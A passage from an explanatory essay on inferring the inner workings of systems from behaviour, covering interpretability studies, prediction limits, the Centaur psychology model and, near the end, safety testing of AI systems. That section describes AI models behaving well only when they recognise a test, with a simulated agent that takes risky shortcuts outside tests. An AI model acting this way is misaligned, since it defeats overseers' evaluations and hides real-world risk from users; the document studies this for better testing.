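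Dalton considers Anthropic's evidence suggestive but not definitive, and says that nobody had yet established that a reasoning model uses a conventional algorithm. The accounts do not necessarily conflict, because there is little reason to expect that a small network trained only to add would work like a general language model.

### Two networks with the same responses

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, built a case in which the match between input and output is exact. They compared two networks of four units that are each either on or off:

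- In the **recurrent network**, each unit reads the other three and should turn on if an odd number of them are on. The units are unreliable, and follow this rule 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time.
- In the **feed-forward chain**, the first unit is on or off at random after the start, and each later unit copies the one before it, correctly 69.7% of the time.

The experimenter sets the first unit and reads the output two steps later, from the first unit of the recurrent network or the third unit of the chain. In the recurrent network, the input reaches the output through all three of the other units. The starting value of each other unit reaches it through only two, so it cancels out. Without errors the output would therefore equal the input. With the errors, it does so 57.8% of the time. In the chain, the output equals the input if both copying steps are right or both are wrong, which has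 a probability of

0.697² + 0.303² ≈ 0.578.

The two results are exactly equal because the researchers chose the chain's reliability to make them so.

But the networks are organised differently. He and his colleagues measured the difference with integrated information, φ, a quantity from a disputed theory of consciousness. Roughly, φ measures how much of a system's influence on its own past and future states would disappear if someone cut the system in the least damaging way. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain, because nothing in the chain feeds into the first unit, so cutting off that unit's inputs makes no difference. Whether or not φ has anything to do with consciousness, it is a property of the inside that the outputs do not determine.

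### Information distance

He and colleagues ask how many trials it would take to establish a claim about a system's inside, such as "φ is greater than 0.1". They start with the evidence from a single trial. If a system gives outcome x with probability P(x), and a rival gives it with probability Q(x), the average evidence per trial against the rival is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x)/Q(x)).

To establish the claim, an experimenter has to rule out every system for which it is false, and the hardest to rule out is the one whose results are closest to the real system's. The information distance D* is the average evidence per trial against that closest rival, when the experimenter divides the trials among the available experiments in the best way:

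D* = max_w inf_θ′ Σ_a w_a KL(P_θ^a ‖ P_θ′^a).

Here θ is the real system, θ′ ranges over the systems for which the claim is false, and w_a is the share of trials spent on experiment a.

If D* is positive, a test that wrongly accepts the claim with probability at most α needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. For α = 0.05 and D* = 0.1, that is about 30 trials.

Suppose that the recurrent network is the real system, and the experimenter can only set the input and read the output after two steps. The claim is false for the chain, but the chain gives every outcome the same probability as the recurrent network, so P(x)/Q(x) is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and D* is 0. When D* is zero, He and colleagues prove that no valid test can accept the claim with a probability above α, even though the claim is true and however many trials the experimenter runs.

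An experimenter who records one of the inner units after the first step can reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the recurrent network in about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

The match depends on reading the output after exactly two steps. After one step, with the chain's output moved to its second unit, the probability of an "on" can differ between the systems by up to 48 percentage points. After three steps, with the output moved to the fourth unit, it can differ by up to 7 points. An observer who could choose the delay could therefore distinguish these two networks from outside. But for any delay chosen in advance, a larger feed-forward network can match the recurrent one at that delay. It needs a new copy of every unit for each step, so a delay of two steps takes 12 units instead of four.

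### Thirty networks that never made a mistake

The same paper also examines 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, trained to read a series of six binary digits and report after each digit whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest machine that can do this has just two states, "odd" and "even", so an outside observer might expect one unit that switches between them.

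To find out which units carry this information, the researchers transplanted activations. Suppose a network reads 100, which has an odd number of ones, and in a separate run reads 110, which has an even number. The researchers copy the activations of some units from the second run into the first, and the network then reads 010. If those units carry the information, the network should answer "odd", as if it had started with 110. Otherwise it should answer "even". The researchers tested every set of units on all 512 combinations of three-digit beginnings and endings, and looked for the smallest set that produced the answer expected from the transplant more than 90% of the time.

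| Units in the smallest sufficient set | Networks |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 4 | 1 |

No network kept the information in one unit, and perfect accuracy did not show whether a network needed two, three or four. Two networks could update "odd" and "even" by the same steps while spreading the information over different numbers of units, so the different numbers are not evidence of three different algorithms.

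The counts also depend on the 90% threshold. During the training of one network, the best set of three units rose past 90%, so the size of the smallest sufficient set fell from four to three, although the network performed the task perfectly before and after the change.

He and colleagues next tried the method on small language models. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. The researchers transplanted the outputs of attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. They compared OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differed from one another only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other random choices in training.

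All six models were at least 98.9% accurate. At the 90% threshold, GPT-2 small needed three heads and the other five models needed two each. At 95%, two of those five needed three heads, while the rest still needed two.

The evidence about random seeds is weaker than this suggests. With two heads, the models that needed a third to reach 95% scored about 91%, while the others scored 96% or 97%. Each model used a different pair of heads, but heads in the same layer have no natural order, so a different head number within a layer means nothing. The models look rather similar inside, since four of the five used one head from layer 8 and one from layer 10, and the fifth used one from layer 8 and one from layer 9.

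A clearer difference appeared among larger models from the Qwen2.5 family, which recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. The version with 1.5 billion weights needed exactly two heads, and the smaller and larger versions needed exactly three. Proving "exactly three" took far more work than proving "at most three". For the version with 3 billion weights, 100 transplants showed that a certain set of three heads was enough, but ruling out every pair took more than 331,000.

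### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In all these studies, researchers had a way of deciding when an internal explanation was correct. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests pick out a single explanation. They chose a task so small that they could list the possibilities. A network with two hidden layers of three units each learned the function XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations. One uses "A or B" and "A and B", and another uses "A but not B" and "B but not A":

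| A | B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network could compute XOR by checking that "A or B" is 1 and "A and B" is 0, or by checking that either "A but not B" or "B but not A" is 1. Both methods produce the same last column in the truth table, so that column does not show which intermediate results the network uses, but one might hope to see them by looking inside the network.

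Researchers usually look for such an explanation in one of two ways. One is to find a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when everything else is removed, and then work out what each unit in it does. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each had about 536 interpretations in which every unit acted consistently as some logical operation. That gave 45,543 explanations in total, not counting versions that only swapped the names of 0 and 1.

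Alternatively, researchers may start with a procedure and look for places in the network that correspond to its intermediate results. They test each correspondence by transplanting activations, as He and colleagues did. Méloux and colleagues tried only two procedures for XOR and found 159 correspondences that passed every test, including some for each procedure.

The problem got worse in larger networks. Increasing each hidden layer from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Keeping only the explanations with the fewest parts still left more than one.

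The first method is an easy test to pass because it checks only the outputs of the extracted circuit. A circuit that produces the right outputs on its own may not be the one that produces them in the whole network. The transplant test is stricter, so the 159 correspondences are the stronger result.

Tiny networks trained on one small task may have an unusual amount of unused capacity. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. They accept that large language models may not have this problem of multiple explanations, but want someone to show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

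### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording (2017) faced the opposite difficulty: they had complete access to a system, but this did not lead to an explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they studied a chip from a 1970s Atari video game system as if it were a brain. Engineers know exactly how this chip works. It fetches instructions from memory one at a time, decodes them, and moves or adds numbers held in small stores called registers. Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it, record every transistor and disable any of them. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

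They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. In 1,565 cases it made no difference, and in 1,560 cases none of the games would start. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but they were not specialised for that game. They belong to circuits that do simple jobs such as adding two binary digits, and a game fails if it needs that job at that point. The reasoning that neuroscientists often apply to brain damage would wrongly label them Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors.

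Recordings were also misleading. Some transistors switched on at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the last point drawn on the screen, although Jonas and Kording knew that these transistors were not directly involved in producing it. A statistical method for finding which areas of the chip influence one another got some connections right, but for one game it missed that the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, influences the registers. Another method extracted patterns of activity that matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory. These signals are important, but finding them did not reveal the cycle of fetching and decoding instructions.

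The simulation is close to a replica of the chip and reproduces its behaviour in detail, but it does not show which transistors make up an adder or what a register is for.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is not a processor, and that they applied the methods naively. They had only three complicated games, each of which uses most of the chip. They think disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. The study is therefore strongest as a warning against inferring what a part does from the tasks that fail without it.

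### What changing a part can settle

An intervention inside a system can distinguish procedures that no input can. The two separate stores and the coupled pair from earlier have identical outputs for ever, but they respond differently when someone changes one of their parts. Suppose an experimenter empties store B at the start, or sets q to 0 in the coupled pair:

| Step | Output of the separate stores, with B emptied | Output of the coupled pair, with q set to 0 |
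|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.2 |

Physiologists can do something similar with circuits like the lobster's. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, a study of the pyloric circuit, cites work on networks of oscillating cells in which injecting current shifted the timing, revealing how strongly individual neurons were connected. Circuits that look identical when left alone may respond differently to the same disturbance.

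Intervention also helps when an experimenter can record only some of the parts. He and colleagues considered networks of five units, two of them hidden. Recordings of the other three, however long, depended only on the product of two numbers that describe how reliable the hidden units are, so values of 0.8 and 0.4 would look the same as 0.4 and 0.8. Setting one hidden unit a single time was enough to distinguish such cases.

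But the experimenter has to decide what counts as a part. In the separate stores, q corresponds to the mixture 0.5A + 0.2B. Setting A to −4/3 and B to 10/3 makes this mixture zero and keeps the total at 2. The outputs are then 2, 0 and −0.2, as in the coupled pair. A real store cannot hold a negative amount, but the units of a neural network can have negative values. Information in a network is often spread over many units, so researchers search for mixtures of units to change, as Dalton did with one of his methods. If any mixture is allowed, interventions cannot distinguish the two systems either. The experimenter needs an independent reason to treat certain mixtures as the real parts, for instance that an injury can destroy one and spare the other.

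A successful intervention may also work through a route that the system does not normally use. Méloux and colleagues mention a dispute about such dormant pathways in neural networks. The lamp box, for example, might contain a manufacturer's test switch that lights the lamp directly. An experimenter who found it could turn the lamp on and off at will and might conclude that the box uses the switch to keep its count, even though the switch never moves when someone presses the button. To avoid this mistake, the experimenter would also have to watch the switch during ordinary presses and check whether the box still works without it.

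## How far can a behavioural model be trusted to predict?

A model can predict what a box will do without resembling the mechanism inside it. For example, the three-place procedure predicts the behaviour of a lamp box with a six-place wheel. To predict well, a model only has to be weakly equivalent to the box for the inputs that will occur.

Nobody knows for certain which inputs the box will receive later. They may be much like the ones in the tests or of a kind that nobody has tried, and the box or its surroundings may change in the meantime. The same test results justify very different amounts of confidence in the model's predictions in these cases.

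### New inputs like the old ones

Suppose a tester picks inputs at random from some source, each independently of the others, and a model matches the box on all of them. If the model's true error rate is ε, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of 0.1% and 3,000 tests, this is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0497.

A model that is wrong at least 0.1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random tests. If a model passes them all, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 0.1%. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the general formula. To have a probability of at least 1 − η of catching an error that occurs at rate ε, a tester needs at least ln(1/η)/ε random tests. With η = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, that is 2,996 tests.

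| Tests passed without an error | Error rate, with 95% confidence | Errors this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | below about 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | below about 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | below about 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | below about 0.0001% | 10 |

An error rate of 10,000 in 10 million predictions would be very good for a psychologist predicting key presses, but too high for a hospital predicting what an infusion pump will do.

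The calculation requires no assumption about what is inside the box. It allows the model to be wrong about some inputs as long as those inputs are rare, so it is consistent with Moore's theorem that no finite experiment can identify an unknown machine.

The tests must be independent. Pressing the button of one lamp box 3,000 times in a row is a single long test, and gives little information about press 3,001. The tester must also choose the model before seeing the results. If a researcher tries 20 models that are each wrong 0.1% of the time, and they make their mistakes on different inputs, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes all 3,000 tests.

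Estimating an error rate from tests assumes that later inputs will come from the same source as the test inputs, which fails when the inputs change. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car, where the tester compares the car's behaviour with what its makers intended rather than with a model's predictions. Suppose that it snows on one test trip in 10,000, and that the car makes a serious mistake on every snowy trip. It still has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 random test trips without a mistake. An owner in the mountains who drives through snow half the time will see a serious mistake on half of all trips, even though the tester's figure of 0.1% was correct for the test trips.

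### Inputs of a new kind

Suppose that all the records of the lamp box come from a machine that presses the button once a second. One model predicts that the lamp is on when the number of presses is a multiple of three. Another predicts that it is on when the number of elapsed seconds is a multiple of three. Both models will pass every further test with that machine. But if someone presses the button every three seconds, the second model predicts that the lamp will be on after every press, when it is on after only one press in three.

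The tester also has to choose a new input for which the models predict different results. Pressing every two seconds would not work if the tester checked the lamp only right after each press, because twice a number is a multiple of three exactly when the number itself is.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that machine learning at the time often left this kind of choice open. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. To test for this, they repeated the training and changed only something arbitrary, such as the random seed. They then ran stress tests on the resulting models, using inputs designed to check particular requirements. A stress test might add noise to photographs, score the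 model separately on different groups of people, or change one detail of an input that should not affect the output.

Models with equal scores on ordinary tests behaved differently under stress. D'Amour and colleagues found this in every application they tried, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patients' health records. How well a model performed under stress depended on choices that nobody had thought important. If the only difference had been that the new inputs were harder, all the models should have got worse by about the same amount. Nobody could have told from the ordinary test scores which model to avoid.

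### Predicting orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns the laws that explain them, which in this case are already known. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses and could predict them almost perfectly, but he could not explain their shape. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from laws that also apply to many other things.

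They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun, each sequence from a different solar system, and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which according to Newton is

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

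where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, the network's forces were poor even after it had seen 1% of the true ones.

Next, the researchers trained the network on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five did not include the distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

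So almost perfect predictions of one quantity did not carry over to a closely related one. This is less surprising given that the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. Every orbit therefore followed Kepler's rules, and the network could have used those rules to predict them all. A planet's mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its path, so keeping track of mass would have done little to improve the predictions of a network that only had to predict paths.

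Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves, and each network's top-ranked move was legal at least about 90% of the time. When they trained the networks further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards often contained mistakes but frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had kept enough information to predict legal moves, which was all their original training required.

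Vafa and colleagues mention that Lemos and others recovered Newton's law from orbits in 2023 with a modified network design, and *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) treats the reason for the failure as an open question. But someone who had seen only the R² of 0.9999 could not have told whether the network had recovered the law.

### Changes to the box or its circumstances

Even familiar inputs can have a new effect if the box changes, as the lamp box does when a contact wears out. People are harder to predict, because they may change their procedure in response to a policy planned using the model.

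In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the forecasting equations that economists had fitted to past data and used to advise governments on new policies. He argued that the equations partly described how people had responded to the old policies, so there was no reason to expect them to hold under new ones. This argument became known as the Lucas critique.

Suppose a bus company replaces each engine at 200,000 miles. Its buses cover six million miles a year, so it buys 30 engines a year, which now cost $8,000 each. A government wants to know how much it would raise by taxing new engines at $10,000 each. An economist who has modelled the company as "replace at 200,000 miles" will predict that the tax raises $300,000 a year from it.

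But the manager may have chosen 200,000 miles in order to keep costs down. Suppose that running an engine costs one cent a mile more for every 25,000 miles it has already done. If c is the rate at which this cost grows and P is the price of an engine, the average cost per mile of replacing engines at x miles is

P/x + cx/2,

plus costs that don't depend on x. This is lowest when x = √(2P/c). At a price of $8,000, the best time to replace an engine is 200,000 miles. At $18,000 it is 300,000 miles, so the company will eventually buy only 20 engines a year and the tax will raise $200,000.

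| | Price $8,000 | Price $18,000 |
|---|---|---|
| "Replaces at 200,000 miles" | 200,000 miles | 200,000 miles |
| "Minimises average cost" | 200,000 miles | 300,000 miles |

While the price stays at $8,000, the two models make the same predictions, so no amount of data from that period can show which to use for the tax. Lucas recommended models of the second kind, which describe what people want and what limits them, because those things are less likely to change with the policy. Rust's model of Harold Zurcher is of this kind. But if the manager replaces engines at 200,000 miles out of habit, the cruder model will be right. (Milton Friedman's argument that economists should judge a model by its predictions, which the next section discusses, does not help to choose between two models that have predicted equally well so far.)

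Putting a model to use can also change the conditions under which it predicts. D'Amour and colleagues cite a program for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on ink marks in the photographs. Doctors had drawn the marks around growths they already considered cancerous, so the marks were a very good clue in the test data. If a clinic used the program to make the first diagnosis, no doctor would have drawn the marks yet.

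### Centaur

Psychologists have recently disputed how far these limits apply to a model called Centaur. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) say it can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

They built it from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model made by Meta. They turned the records of 160 psychological experiments into plain text that described, trial by trial, what each person saw and did. The records contained 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. They then added new weights to Llama, equal in number to 0.15% of the existing ones, and trained only those to predict the choices.

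A model's score in these tests is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the person's actual choice, so lower scores are better. The table converts each score s back into a typical probability, e^(−s). The specialised models are those psychologists had written for particular kinds of experiment.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
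| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar experiment, new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none |

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the people in each experiment and tested it on the rest (first row). Centaur outperformed the specialised models in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had such a model. This is good evidence about how well Centaur predicts the behaviour of new people in the same experiments.

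The other rows test newer inputs, though some are newer than others. In the second, the experimenters kept the same task but replaced spaceships with magic carpets. The third used a task with three options, and the training data had included similar tasks with two options and with more than three. Random guessing would score 33% on that task, so the specialised model did badly, which partly explains Centaur's large lead. Logical reasoning was the least familiar subject in the table, and there was no specialised model to compare with Centaur. Centaur also predicted behaviour better than Llama in six further kinds of experiment outside its training data, including moral decisions and economic games.

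### What the critics tested

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues gave Centaur some simple tests of their own. The university's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Critics said it recalled far too many digits and responded at superhuman speed (O'Grady, 2025, *Science*). Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly remember about seven, and Bowers could prompt it to respond in one millisecond, according to a republished version of the story, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*.

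These failures are evidence against the claim that Centaur can simulate any experiment, but they don't cast doubt on its scores for new people in familiar experiments, because those scores weren't evidence about memory for digits.

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* argues that much of Centaur's advantage in the familiar experiments comes from patterns in the order of people's choices. Centaur outperformed specialised models even when the researchers gave it no description of a task. When they removed the earlier choices, it did worse than those models in some other tasks.

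Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran similar tests on the four tasks for which Centaur had predicted people best:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks.
- They removed everything except the series of keys that the person had pressed. Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four.
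- They replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time. Centaur mostly ignored the order and still beat the specialised models on all four.

Centaur did significantly better with the original text than in any of these conditions, so it was using some of the task information. Liu and Ding still conclude that it does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

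The second test is the strongest evidence for this. In the first, a reader could often work out the task from the descriptions of the trials. In the third, the text also recorded which keys the person had pressed, and they were not always J, so a good predictor should conclude that the person was ignoring the instruction to press J, and ignore it too. The second test shows that a predictor can beat a specialised model on some tasks without knowing what the task is, so beating the specialised model on those tasks is not evidence that the predictor has captured how people do them.

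A shortcut of this kind can also make a model look better at prediction than at simulation. Suppose a person switches between two keys once every ten trials. The rule "same key as last time" predicts 90% of the choices if the model receives the person's actual choice after every trial. If the model uses its own previous choices instead, it repeats the same key forever.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur by having it play whole experiments by itself. In a task about when to explore unfamiliar options, it averaged 54.12 points, against 52.78 for people, and explored in a similar way. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) concludes from its own simulations, which included the same task, that Centaur cannot yet generate human behaviour reliably. On a card-sorting test outside the training data, a specialised model was better than Centaur at both predicting people's choices and producing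 similar ones. Centaur was much more likely than people to keep using a rule that had stopped working.

### Whether Centaur explains anything

Some critics would object to Centaur even if it passed all these tests. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that it is unclear what psychologists would learn if it did, because their main goal is to explain behaviour. Bowers compares Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which can show the same time although they work differently. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity.

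*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that the 160 experiments were different tasks for the people taking part, but that Centaur had the same task every time, which was to continue a story about somebody in an experiment. The paper accepts that Centaur may be getting steadily better at this.

The objection is strongest against claims like the title of an announcement from Binz's institute, Helmholtz Munich, *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. "Thinks like us" sounds like a claim about the steps that lead to a choice, which scores for predicting choices cannot establish. Binz and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they call a model that predicts behaviour in many settings a first step towards a unified theory. In the republished story, Binz suggests that researchers could use Centaur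 to try out experiments before running them with people, or to develop new theories.

Their best support for this reply is a worked example. In a 2014 experiment, people chose between two products after seeing which ones each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had approved. Given the records, another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people chose the product with more approvals and followed the most reliable expert if there was a tie. This rule predicted people's choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but not as well as Centaur did.

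Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted correctly and the rule had not. In all of them, the person had chosen the product with fewer approvals but the support of a more reliable expert. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations produced a model that predicted about as well as Centaur. Centaur's predictions had helped the researchers see that the rule was incomplete and where to look for what was missing, although they did not explain the choices themselves.

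That experiment was part of Centaur's training data. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports a similar success with a slightly different version, in which the products had graded ratings. The paper suggests three reasons why Centaur's simulations remained useful: the task closely resembled a familiar one, nobody told the participants whether they had chosen correctly, and the trials were independent. It argues that the case for using human participants instead gets stronger the further an experiment is from the training data.

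### Safety tests of AI systems

Developers test an AI system before release by giving it many prompts and checking what it does. Suppose they want it to refuse all requests for help with burglary, and it refuses every one in the tests. It may be following the rule they intended, or it may be following the rule "refuse if the prompt looks like a test". Researchers have reported that some AI models behave differently when they can recognise a test.

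Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that tests of behaviour alone cannot separate two such rules. The proof has three assumptions:

- The tests cover only a finite number of possible conversations.
- The system can respond to cues that are connected with being tested, such as the layout of a prompt.
- There are two possible rules that lead to the same behaviour in every tested conversation but different behaviour in some others.

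Under these assumptions, both rules give every possible set of test results the same probability, so nobody can tell from the results which rule the system follows. The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The cue makes extra testing useless. An experimenter can expose a lamp box that changes its rule after 1,000 presses by continuing to 2,000, but a system that behaves well whenever it detects a test will keep passing no matter how many tests are run.

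Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that have to cross a grid without falling into lava. The bridge always has guardrails beside it in the test layouts, but only half the time in the layouts that represent real use. One agent always avoids the lava, and the other takes a risky short cut when it sees few guardrails. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each agent failed, out of 100,000 runs in each setting.

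| | Tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Agent that responds to guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The second agent failed eight times in 100,000 tests. If real use had resembled the tests, its developer could have been 95% confident of a failure rate below 0.02%. The true rate was more than 2,000 times higher than that.

This can happen without the agent intending to deceive. The same reasoning applies to Srivastava's car in the snow and to a system that accidentally learned to rely on guardrails and gets lost without them. Suppose the condition that triggers a failure occurs in one test in 10,000 but in half of all real uses. Srivastava calculates that after 1,000 random tests, no method of estimating the real failure rate from the outputs can guarantee an average error of less than about 11 percentage points.

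These arguments show that a second rule is possible, but not that it is likely. They also show that a pocket calculator could give wrong answers only outside the shop. We don't worry about that because we know how engineers build calculators, and they have no reason to include such a rule. We know much less about what training produces in a large neural network, and D'Amour and colleagues found that training can produce models that differ only outside the ordinary tests.

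Santos-Grueiro sees some value in behavioural tests. One clear failure proves that a system does not always follow the intended rule. A long series of successes puts an upper bound on how often it breaks the rule under the tested conditions. Developers can also check whether its good behaviour survives particular changes, such as new wording.

Developers can also make the tests harder to recognise. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any behaviour can differ between tests and real use by at most √(2I), where I is the information that a system's observations give about whether it is in a test. If the only cue is a yes-or-no signal that would let the system guess correctly 55% of the time, and tests and real uses are equally common, then I is about 0.005 and the difference can be at most about 10 percentage points. A difference that large would still be far too much for a dangerous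 behaviour, but this limit is much better than none.

Srivastava also recommends monitoring systems after release. Real uses come from the right source by definition, and if half of them trigger a failure, there is a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one failure in the first ten uses. But monitoring detects a failure only after it has occurred, so Srivastava recommends looking for evidence inside the system too.

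## Are such models true descriptions or only useful ones?

A researcher whose model has passed every test so far can make two claims about it. The first is that the model describes what happens inside the box, which would make it either true or false. The second is that it is a good way to calculate what the box will do, in which case it can only be more or less useful. Philosophers call the first view realism and the second instrumentalism, and several have defended positions in between.

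### Fitting a child's thinking

Von Glasersfeld, who described the black box as an observer's concept, later worked with the mathematics educator Leslie Steffe on how children learn arithmetic. Von Glasersfeld and Steffe (1991), in *Conceptual Models in Educational Research and Practice*, point out that children struggling with a sum usually follow some method, although it may look very strange to an adult. To find it, a researcher has to imagine steps, built from adult concepts, that would lead from the question to what the child says and does. Nobody can then compare the model with the child's thought. At most, a researcher can hope that the model fits the observations so far and "remains viable in the face of new observations".

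Unlike behaviourists, von Glasersfeld and Steffe want teachers to know why a child expects a method to work, so that they can help the child change it. A teacher who only wanted correct answers would not need a model of the pupil. They describe a method as a scheme, made up of a situation the child recognises, an action, and a result the child expects. A child may change a scheme when the expected result fails to appear. For example, a child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will expect 52 − 17 to be 45. If the child counts out 52 beads and removes 17, only 35 will be left. The lesson also tests the teacher's model, because the child might not be surprised if the teacher had guessed the wrong scheme.

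Von Glasersfeld (2001), in *The Radical Constructivist View of Science*, applies the same reasoning to all knowledge. He borrows Einstein's comparison of a physicist to a man trying to understand a closed watch. The man sees the hands move and hears the ticking, and he may picture a mechanism to explain both, but he can never compare his picture with the real one. Von Glasersfeld therefore replaces truth with "functional fit". An animal that survives fits its surroundings without being a picture of them, and he thinks a successful theory fits experience in the same way. He cites as evidence theories that served people well but were later rejected, such as the earth-centred universe and fixed continents. Some critics accuse him of denying reality, but he replies that he denies only that "we can rationally know a reality beyond our experience".

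The obvious objection is that a watchmaker can open the watch. Von Glasersfeld could answer that seeing the gears is only another experience, but so was seeing the hands move, and the watchmaker now knows about both in the same way. The general argument therefore gives no special reason to doubt models of what is inside a sealed box. The claim about children is narrower and more plausible, because it is unclear what it would mean to open a mind and look at a thought.

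### Friedman's billiard player

The economist Milton Friedman also judged models by their usefulness, but he did not think a system's inner workings were impossible to know. In the 1940s, economists had argued about whether businessmen make decisions by comparing marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) with marginal revenue (the income that unit brings in). In a 1953 essay, Friedman considered this question largely irrelevant. He thought businessmen obviously do not solve the economists' equations, and he judged the theory by whether firms behave as if they did.

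Milton Friedman compared firms to an expert billiard player. We could predict the player's shots very well by assuming he knows the formulas for the paths of the balls, judges every angle exactly and calculates at lightning speed. Nobody believes he does this. We trust the predictions because he would not be an expert unless he could somehow get the same results. Similarly, a firm that came nowhere near maximising its expected returns would lose money and shrink, whether it made its decisions by habit, by chance or by calculation. The firms that remain therefore behave roughly as if they had calculated correctly.

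Friedman's best argument is about how realistic an assumption needs to be. A body that falls in a vacuum for t seconds travels

s = ½gt²,

where g is about 32 feet per second per second, so it falls 64 feet in two seconds. The air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch. We cannot tell whether that is close enough to zero by looking at the number. It is close enough for a compact ball dropped from a roof, but not for a feather. For a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, the formula soon goes wrong even though the air is thinner there. The only way to find out whether the assumption is good enough is to see whether the formula predicts well. According to Friedman, a hypothesis must therefore include a statement of the circumstances in which it works.

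According to an essay on the economics website Evonomics, Friedman's comparison "tells us nothing about billiard players" and his argument is circular. Part of the prediction does follow from the word "expert", since an expert is someone who makes such shots.

A more serious problem is finding out when the model works. Suppose someone tilts the table slightly. A player who really used the formulas could allow for the tilt as soon as he knew the angle, but one who had learned by practice would probably miss. We could foresee this if we knew how he aims, but not from the as-if model alone. The philosopher Daniel Hausman made a similar point in 1992 about buying a used car. A buyer who could observe all the car's future journeys would have no reason to look under the bonnet, but buyers get only a short test drive, so the condition of the engine is useful evidence.

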